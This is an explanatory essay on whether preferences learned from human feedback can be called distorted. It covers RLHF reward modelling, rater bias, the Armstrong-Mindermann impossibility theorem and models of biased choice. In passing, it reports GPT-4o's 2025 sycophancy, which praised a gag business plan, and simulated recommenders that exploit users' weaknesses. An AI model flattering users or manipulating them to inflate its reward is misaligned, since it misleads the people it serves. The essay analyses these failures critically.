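# Can learned preferences be called distorted without a standard of true preference?

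## What it means to call a preference distorted

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose, rank or rate. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily. In their best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

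Researchers who use these methods often describe the human judgements as biased, because people get tired, misread, fall for confident prose and like to hear that they are right. On this view, a recorded choice (the expressed preference) is only evidence of what the person really wants (the underlying preference), and a good method should correct for the gap between them. But calling an expressed preference distorted means claiming that it departs systematically from some standard, and the recorded choices do not include the standard needed to correct it.

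Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan and gets two replies. One praises the plan as original and urges the user to go ahead. The other points out that the plan understates its costs and ignores an obvious competitor. The user rates the flattering reply higher. The dataset entry is the same whether the user wanted an honest assessment but was swayed by the praise, already knew about the costs and wanted encouragement, or had no settled view and just clicked on one.

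OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI later listed among the changes that may have made the model more flattering. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, one user reported that ChatGPT had called a gag business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is a standard, but it is also a set of expressed preferences, recorded later, and collecting more ratings can't show that later preferences deserve more trust than earlier ones.

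### From comparisons to rewards

A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual assumption links the scores to the choice like this:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. In this model, each answer has a hidden strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed choices as "a noisy reflection of these underlying strengths".

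The number β is the rationality parameter: how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. Say the flattering reply scores 1 point more than the critical one. At β = 1 the user picks it 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 the figure is about 52%, hardly better than a coin toss, and at β = 5 it is above 99%. A β of zero means purely random choice, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the higher-scoring answer. (The same textbook also uses β for something unrelated, the strength of the penalty that keeps a model in training close to its starting point.)

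Fitting uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison in the dataset, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave the flattering reply a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose that reply and 1.31 when the rater chose the critical one. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss small. With β fixed at 1 and 73 in 100 raters choosing flattery, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is almost exactly 1. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

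Even without bias, comparisons can't separate how strongly a person prefers something from how carefully they choose. A reward difference of 1 with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward option, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 0.1. The comparisons determine only the product. A user who mildly prefers flattery and chooses carefully therefore looks just like one who strongly prefers it and chooses carelessly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out that many papers leave β out, which implicitly sets it to 1. They instead estimated β in a calibration phase. They told people (some simulated, some real) which reward to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each of four such rewards, and chose the β that best explained how often people missed the target. A fitted β gave better results than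 the default, and overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it, because a learner that assumes careful choice interprets mistakes as preferences.

The calibration works because the experimenter already knows the right answer. Ghosal and colleagues note that β can also be fitted without a known reward, by averaging over the possible rewards, but that requires assuming beforehand how likely each reward is. There is no known reward to calibrate against when someone wants feedback on a business plan. Separating wants from errors in general is harder than fitting β, because the same behaviour fits very different combinations of the two, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018.

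### Noise and bias

Noise is random error that averages out over many observations, while bias is error in a constant direction and does not average out. Suppose that raters would split evenly between two replies without outside influence. Chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 comparisons, and by half a point in a sample of 10,000. If an influence then pushes every rater 3 points towards the first reply, the push is hard to distinguish from random error in the small sample. In the large sample, the estimate settles at 53%, give or take half a point. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the 3-point error.

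Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace such a push through the whole RLHF process. They hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to favour replies that offer immediate validation. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points, the pooled probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model fitted to that figure scores the validating reply about 0.12 higher than the alternative, whereas the two would have tied without the push.

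This seemingly harmless shift can have a large effect once training optimises against the score. In the idealised case, the odds of producing the favoured reply grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in a deployed system. But the algebra doesn't depend on their account of distress. It applies to any constant shift, including one from a preference for replies that agree with the user, which earlier studies have found in existing preference data.

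The rationality parameter, β, models people's errors as random, and more frequent when the options are close. It has no term for systematic errors such as framing effects, loss aversion or anchoring on the first number seen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts this among its main failings. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved reward learning even when people's errors were systematic. This may be because a low β makes the learner trust the data less, which limits the damage from errors of any kind, although β doesn't indicate the direction of those errors.

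The 3-point push counts as bias because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take the unstrained rater as their reference. Someone could argue instead that a person who has spent months with distressing material may be a better judge of what comforts people in distress. On that view, which fits the labels equally well, the unstrained raters are wrong by 3 points in the opposite direction.

### Distorted relative to what

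In experiments the reference is usually explicit. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a conceptual framework from 2024, defines biased feedback as feedback with systematic error, and proposes to estimate the error by comparing the feedback with a reference set of pre-labelled data. This is straightforward for a simulated robot on a grid, because the experimenter wrote the reward, but for opinions about a business plan someone has to label the reference set, and those labels are expressed preferences too. Asking more people does not solve this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a single score that depends on who compared what, on the assumed model of choice and on the loss function, rather than a neutral human preference.

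One test, whether people agree with themselves, seems to need no outside standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. The paper proposes checking that a label is stable over time and across equivalent wordings before treating it as a preference. In its analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

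Consistency tests can detect a user who clicked arbitrarily, but a user who rates flattery above criticism every time, in any wording, will pass them. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly concede that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is perfectly stable but may still be measuring something other than what the researcher intended. Calling a stable preference distorted therefore requires another kind of standard, and the literature offers five main candidates.

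- A correct answer, fixed independently of the person choosing: if the plan's costs really are understated, a rating that rewards a reply for calling them sound is off by that measure, whatever the user feels.
- The way the preference arose, so that a want produced by manipulation, or by getting used to having no better option, counts for less than one with a cleaner history.
- An idealised self, meaning what the person would want with full information and no errors of reasoning.
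- The outcome of fair discussion, or what people hold after talking the matter through with others under conditions that give everyone a proper hearing.
- The person's own reflection, which asks what the person endorses after examining their own wants and reasons.

These senses of "distorted" can conflict over a single rating. For example, the user may have already corrected the costs in a later draft and want encouragement before a meeting with the bank. The flattering reply is still wrong about the plan on the page, but the user may stand by the rating after thinking it over. Another user, who has heard nothing but praise for years and has come to expect it, might also endorse the rating on reflection, while a critic who looks at where the taste for praise came from would not.

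The standards also differ in who can apply them. A researcher can check for harms without asking the user, but only the user can do the reflecting. An idealised self is hypothetical, so someone else has to report what it would want. The question of who is entitled to do this predates machine learning. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas addressed the closely related question of who, if anyone, may call another person's consciousness false.

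### How often researchers name a standard

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on aligning AI with human values against a fixed list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values", and that 82% used preferences in place of values. They judged that 90% treated values as measurable and that 87% used utility maximisation, meaning they trained or modelled a system as maximising a single score.

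Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016–24 that cite them, and kept 94 after sorting by citations and discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. All four starting papers concern training from human preferences or the assistants that result from it, so a high count for preferences is partly due to how the sample was chosen. Two annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but this agreement was weak after accounting for chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more often on whether preferences stood in for values (86%, with a kappa of 0.47). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would turn 79% into a minority.

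Researchers sometimes leave the standard out deliberately. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, draw attention to an influential 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues did not define the two words, and wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". That choice is defensible because their aim was to test a training technique. But a critic who calls those ratings distorted has to supply a standard, because the raters were never given one.

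### The social-choice measure called "distortion"

Some of the literature defines "distortion" precisely, but that definition does not answer the question here. The term comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt it to chatbots. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method obtains, in the worst case over all populations of users, so a value of 1 is perfect.

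In an invented population of 100 users, sixty get a utility of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, and forty get 0 from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If everyone chooses very reliably (β = 50), A wins about 60% of the comparisons, so a method that goes by wins selects A, and the measure for this population is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. At β = 5, the sixty choose A only about 62% of the time, the forty choose B almost every time, and B wins. Less reliable choosing helps here because how often users pick the answer they like less depends on how strongly they feel.

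This is why the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove get worse as β rises. For large β, and without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, RLHF has a worst-case ratio of at least roughly β. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in comparisons, has a worst-case ratio of about β/2, and no method can guarantee better when each user supplies a single comparison. When the model's distance from its starting point is limited, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially in β, while Nash learning's bound stays the same.

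These results concern the information lost when a method combines many people's choices into one score. They don't show whether the utilities were the right ones to begin with, since the definition measures every method against users' "true utilities" and assumes that choices follow from them through the comparison formula. Gölz and colleagues note that with many independent comparisons of each pair from a single user, fitting the formula would recover that user's utilities up to a constant, and the social-choice measure of distortion would equal 1. In the business plan example, a user who reliably rates flattery above criticism has, by assumption, a higher utility for flattery, so a chatbot that learns to flatter this user gets a perfect score.

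## Behaviour alone fits any preference: the Armstrong and Mindermann theorem

Gölz and colleagues could recover a user's utilities from choices because they assumed a formula linking the two. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without such an assumption, behaviour reveals nothing about preferences, because any behaviour is compatible with any preference. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which refers to their further claim that choosing the simplest explanation does not help.

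Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers the reward someone is pursuing from their actions. Their argument also covers ratings of a chatbot's answers, because giving a rating is an action.

### Rewards, planners and policies

The set-up is a simple world with finite lists of states and actions, a starting state, and probabilities for which state follows when a person takes an action. Models of this type usually include a reward, but here the observer has to find it.

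- The policy, π, is what the person does in each state.
- A reward function, R, gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a weak-willed one returns something worse.

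A person is then a pair (p, R), and a pair is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also make the generous assumption that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so collecting more data can't help.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

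The proof is short and relies on a planner that describes a person whose wants have no effect on their actions. Nobody believes people are like that, but no observation of behaviour rules this planner out, and excluding it by assumption leaves many others that also fit. Observation barely restricts the choice of planner, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward is still a candidate.

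Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the one between rewards that differ only by a constant or in scale. Watching someone in only one environment also leaves open what they would want in another. Watching them in more environments can reduce that uncertainty, but it does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown.

### The dieter and the cake

Suppose a person tells friends about their diet, buys fruit at the supermarket, and eats cake when someone offers it at a party. Each row below gives a planner and a reward that together produce exactly this behaviour.

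| What the person wants | How wants become actions | What eating the cake was |
|---|---|---|
| Good health, and friends who know about the diet | Weak-willed: pursues these wants except when someone offers cake | A lapse |
| Fruit at home, cake at parties, and a reputation for discipline | Fully rational | A treat |
| To do whatever they in fact do (reward 1 for that action, 0 for any other) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A success, like everything else they do |
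| To do anything else (reward −1 for the action they take, 0 for any other) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | A failure, like everything else they do |
| Nothing (reward 0 for every action) | Indifferent: follows π regardless of reward | Neither |
| Bad health, and friends who know nothing about a diet | Works against these wants except when someone offers cake | A rare success |

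Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs degenerate. These pairs fit the behaviour perfectly but clearly don't describe what anyone wants. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the "good health" pair gives the "bad health" pair, and the two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

All six pairs make the same predictions about the dieter, so a method that predicts people's choices perfectly may still be completely wrong about what they want. An assistant trying to help the dieter will keep cake out of the way if it interprets eating cake as a lapse, but will order more if it interprets it as a treat.

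In an example this small, "fruit at home, cake at parties" is hardly different from a reward for doing whatever the person does. With a real person, the sensible explanation would need more and more detail: cake at parties but not at work, except on birthdays, and less of it after a visit to the doctor. The degenerate explanations need none of this, because they start from the behaviour itself. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the simplest explanation will be the right one.

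### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Machine learning researchers normally get around impossibility results of this kind in the same way, by preferring simple hypotheses. To test whether this works here, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

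For any behaviour, running the program for the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward yields the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into a degenerate pair. The greedy pair needs a reward that returns 1 when the action matches π and 0 otherwise, plus a planner that loops through the actions and picks the highest-scoring one. The indifferent pair needs a reward of zero and a planner that ignores its input and runs π. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both parts of a pair also takes little extra code, so "wants health, is weak-willed" and its opposite are about equally complex.

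These claims depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add no more than a small constant to a program's length, and they leave the size of that constant to intuition. The argument would fail in a language where "pick the highest" took a million lines.

They also conjecture that the pair people would accept as reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. One argument is that such a pair has to contain a lot of information about bias. In experiments on anchoring, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy and indifferent pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, so they need none of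 this detail. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from errors.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but behaviour is complex too. If people really do have wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain exactly those two parts. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it would have to add something to that program. In the standard formalisation of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so an advantage of ten bits would make the reasonable pair about a thousand times as likely as a degenerate one.

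The opposite pair is harder to dismiss. One reasonable language might express "maximise" in fewer bits than "minimise", and another might do the reverse, but whether the dieter wants to be healthy should not depend on which language we choose. Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if the measure includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

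### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose an assistant now acts for the person in a new environment. Its regret is the reward the best available plan would earn minus the reward its own plan earns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every plan has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any plan could have.

To see why, suppose R is the reward for which the best and worst plans are furthest apart, scoring 10 and −10. The largest possible regret is then 20. A plan that scores 6 under R has a regret of 4 if R is what the person wants. If the person wants the opposite, the plan scores −6 when 10 was possible, so its regret is 16. A cautious plan that scores 0 under R has a regret of 10 in both cases, and no plan can guarantee less.

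Watching the person beforehand does not improve this guarantee, because R and −R are both compatible with whatever the person did. The worst case includes people who want the reverse of everything they seem to want. An assistant that gives this possibility a one-in-a-million chance can expect to do much better on average, but it did not get that probability from the behaviour.

### Normative assumptions

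Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. They compare their theorem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The person's reward is the "ought" and their behaviour is the "is". To infer the reward from the behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the planner, which is how the person's wants influence their actions.

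The comparison is not exact. If the dieter's wish for health is a state of their brain, then it is a fact like any other, and the observer's difficulty is more that too many explanations fit the evidence. Hume's problem appears when the brain contains both a wish for health and an appetite for cake, and the observer has to decide which is the preference and which is the weakness. A full description of both impulses would not settle that. Jürgen Habermas similarly demanded a standard from critics who call other people's consciousness false.

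*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of the assumptions a learner would need. Some are too obvious for people to state, such as the assumption that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others rank a person's wants, for example by putting moral values above taste, or correct them by removing prejudices the person would rather not have. Still others extend existing wants to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

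The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then presses a second button instead. Depending on what we assume the agent wants, the switch could be an instruction it wants to follow, or it could be interfering with an agent that wants the first button pressed all along. For a human, the switch could be an advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product, and conclude that they really like it. They propose that a system has overridden a person's reward when it leads the person to act in ways that score badly by that reward. This definition works only if someone has already decided what the person's reward was.

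### Speech and brain activity as evidence

The dieter's announcement of what they want can't by itself show which of the six pairs in the table is correct. Speaking is an action, so the policy already includes the announcement, and all six pairs predict it. To treat it as evidence of a wish for health, an observer has to assume that people's statements about their wants are accurate, at least under certain conditions.

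The blog post *Normative assumptions* considers training a system to detect lies and half-truths and discount them, but the labels on the training examples are also things that people have said. Regret looks more promising. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is describing themselves as irrational, which suggests the rule that people did not really want what they regret. This rule is sensible, but it is still an assumption and will sometimes be wrong. For example, the dieter might enjoy cake without reservation and express regret because the other guests expect it.

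Brain activity could provide a different kind of evidence, because the theorem concerns only behaviour, and two people can do the same thing for different internal reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

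If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chances of winning with a function called "card estimate" and call if they were above half, while the other would use "player estimate" and call if they were below half. But the names would help only if they described what the functions do, and neurons have no such labels.

In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied only that a post on the subject was coming. Byrnes's guess fits the poker example, because looking inside Alice's brain would rule out many explanations, but we would still need a rule for which internal states count as wanting.

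### Agreement about who is irrational

People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. If someone walks into a glass door, nobody concludes that they wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but note that the theorem applies to humans as much as to machines. People must therefore share some assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation.

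*Normative assumptions* tries to identify one of these assumptions by changing the anchoring experiment. In the usual version, people hear a low random number and then offer less for a product. In a second version, they offer less after the seller insults them. In a third, they also learn that the insult and their response will be broadcast to the world. The post classes the first reduction as a bias and the last as perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is similar each time, so the verdict depends on what the judge thinks should matter to a buyer, which may include a public insult but not a random number.

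A commenter on the post extended this argument to money pumps, which economists often use to show that a preference is irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive to a person but together leave them poorer. The commenter pointed out that someone who enjoyed making those trades would be paying for entertainment. People reject that explanation because they don't think anyone enjoys such trades, a belief about human psychology that the trades themselves don't establish.

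The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. For glass doors, the shared assumptions are probably good enough to build into a machine. The dieter is a harder case, because some people would call eating the cake a failure of will and others would call it a sensible way to enjoy a party.

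### Assuming a decision rule

Observers can recover a person's preferences once they assume how that person makes decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this in a framework called inverse decision theory. Its main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

The doctor can make two kinds of mistake. The loss is c, a number between 0 and 1, for treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c for failing to treat one who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating. The doctor minimises expected loss by treating whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 20% therefore has c = 0.2, and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

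The observer finds c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decisions change. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this takes about ln(2/δ)/(dε) decisions, where ε is the acceptable error in c, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and d measures how common borderline patients are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that d = 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The method fails if every case is clear, because any competent doctor then treats all the patients who are certainly having a heart attack and none of the others, however they weigh the two mistakes.

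The method also works for some imperfect doctors. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the calculation is much the same but uses a probability based on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, the method needs more decisions and an additional technical condition. But Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal is not enough, because c would then remain uncertain even with unlimited decisions.

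None of this contradicts the theorem, because the method relies on assumptions about the doctor as well as on behaviour. It assumes that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which excludes a doctor who is trying to harm patients and failing. It also assumes that the doctor weighs probabilities correctly. A doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad but overestimates the risk, so that a 20% chance feels like 50%, would also start treating at 20%, and the method would wrongly report c = 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell list the assumption that people minimise expected cost among their limitations, and note that behavioural economists have proposed other models of how people decide under uncertainty.

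*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well can recover more of their preferences by making a stronger assumption about their behaviour. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, behaviour reveals the learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, not how they rank the others. If the observer assumes that choices follow the reward with random error, as in the formula with β, the paper can bound the error in the recovered reward. The paper acknowledges that this second assumption does not suit humans very well, because it requires a person to estimate every reward perfectly.

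Another idea is to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. In a note on a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah asked whether machine learning could find the biases and the reward together, and summarised the answer as "Not without more assumptions." *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tested a planner that training could adjust to fit a person's behaviour. This sometimes estimated the reward better than a wrong assumption about the person did, but replacing an exact planner with a trainable approximation lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. The paper recommends combining learning with what is known about human biases, and models with named biases supply that kind of information.

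### What knowing the irrationalities adds

Gorman and Armstrong assume that an observer who knew a person's planner could work backwards from the behaviour to the reward. They acknowledge that this does not follow from the formal definitions. The indifferent planner, for example, returns the same policy for every reward, so an observer could not infer the reward from that policy. Gorman and Armstrong therefore set aside preferences that would make no difference to a person's actions in any conceivable situation.

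Their main concern is what else a system could do with the information. They simulated a video recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers and lists. The probability that the user finishes a video is e^(−a² − b²), where a is the video's distance from the user's preferences and b is its distance from the user's irrationalities. Watching benefits the user only if the video is close enough to their preferences to be better than what they would otherwise have done with the time.

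A recommender that knew both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video closest to the user's preferences, users finished only 46% of the videos, but their average reward was about +3. Recommenders that began by knowing only the preferences or only the irrationalities were equally good at getting users to finish videos, but the one that knew the irrationalities did more harm. The one that knew the preferences became more harmful as it learned what else kept people watching. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour.

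The simulation supports the warning about exploitation, but the recommendation is hard to put into practice, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were preferences and which were weaknesses. Both kinds of feature enter the viewing formula in the same way. If the labels were swapped, so that users enjoyed cliffhangers and had a weakness for storylines, every probability of finishing a video would stay the same. The recommender that had served users best would then be choosing videos to match their weaknesses, and the viewing records would not show the difference.

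## Inferring what people want from their lapses: models with named biases

Gorman and Armstrong decided for themselves which features of a video counted as weaknesses. Researchers can rely less on their own judgement when psychologists have described a weakness precisely enough to write it as a formula. They put the formula into the planner, then work backwards from people's actions to what they want.

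In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences using models of people who hold false beliefs or are swayed by nearby rewards. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A method that treats errors as random infers from the daily smoking that the person values cigarettes.

### Preferences that reverse with distance

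People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward worth u that is d days away has a present value of u/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k = 1 and a person can choose between a reward of 10 on a certain day and a reward of 15 three days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Present value of the 10 | Present value of the 15 |
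|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.75 |

The rewards never change, but the person's preference does. Ten days ahead, the person prefers the reward of 15. Five days ahead, the person values the two equally, and from then on prefers the reward of 10, by a wide margin once it is available.

Most work on inferring rewards assumes exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the 15 is worth about 9% more than the 10, however far off both rewards are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal. Yet many people do reverse, and would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

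### Alice, Beth and the donut store

Evans and colleagues built this formula into a simulated grid town, where an agent walks around looking for somewhere to eat. The town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, one slightly closer to the starting point. Each place gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the time.

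Alice sets out on the shortest path to the cafe, which passes the farther of two donut stores, and goes into that store. A fully rational agent would have little reason to take this route. If she wanted donuts, the nearer store would have been a shorter walk, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store.

The model explains the two walks with two kinds of planner. A naive planner, like Alice, assumes it will value things later as it does now. She sets out for the cafe because it looks better from a distance, and doesn't foresee that she will want a donut when she is next to the store. A sophisticated planner, like Beth, predicts its own later choices correctly, so she stays away from the store.

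Formally, the expected utility of taking action a in state s, considered from a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(α·EU), and α does the same job as the rationality parameter β. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner uses a delay of d + 1, as if the future choice will look the way it looks from here. The sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, which is what both planners will actually use when the moment comes.

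To infer what an agent wants, the model considers many possible agents. Each has its own utilities, its own beliefs about which places are open, a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a value of α. All values within set ranges start out equally likely. The model then works out how probable the observed walk would be for each agent, and Bayes' rule makes an agent more credible in proportion:

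P(agent | walk) ∝ P(walk | agent) × P(agent)

Suppose a naive agent who prefers the cafe would take Alice's walk 30% of the time, and an erratic agent who prefers donuts would take it 3% of the time. If both descriptions of Alice were equally likely before the walk, the first is ten times as likely as the second after it.

If we assume that Alice knows the town, her walk has two possible explanations. Either she chooses very erratically or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, another explanation for her walk is that she was heading for noodles and settled for the cafe.

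Evans and colleagues also applied the model to three walks by one agent, who ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. They inferred a 59% probability, give or take 5 points, that the agent prefers the cafe, because the trip there was a detour like Beth's, which is hard to explain if the agent prefers donuts. Using a version without time inconsistency, they inferred that the agent prefers donuts and that the trip to the cafe was random error. The 59% rises if erratic agents are assumed from the outset to be less likely.

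### How human judges explained the same walks

Alice is fictional, so Evans and colleagues had no record of what she wanted and compared the model with people's judgements instead. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. But they had already seen two walks suggesting that the agent preferred the cafe. The ratings show that people recognise temptation once they know what someone wants, which is easier than working out what someone wants from a lapse.

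The second experiment removed this help. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words and without knowing whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, and the model's three highest-scoring explanations were also the participants' top three. Both the model and the participants ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. For example, some participants thought Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or liked the other one better.

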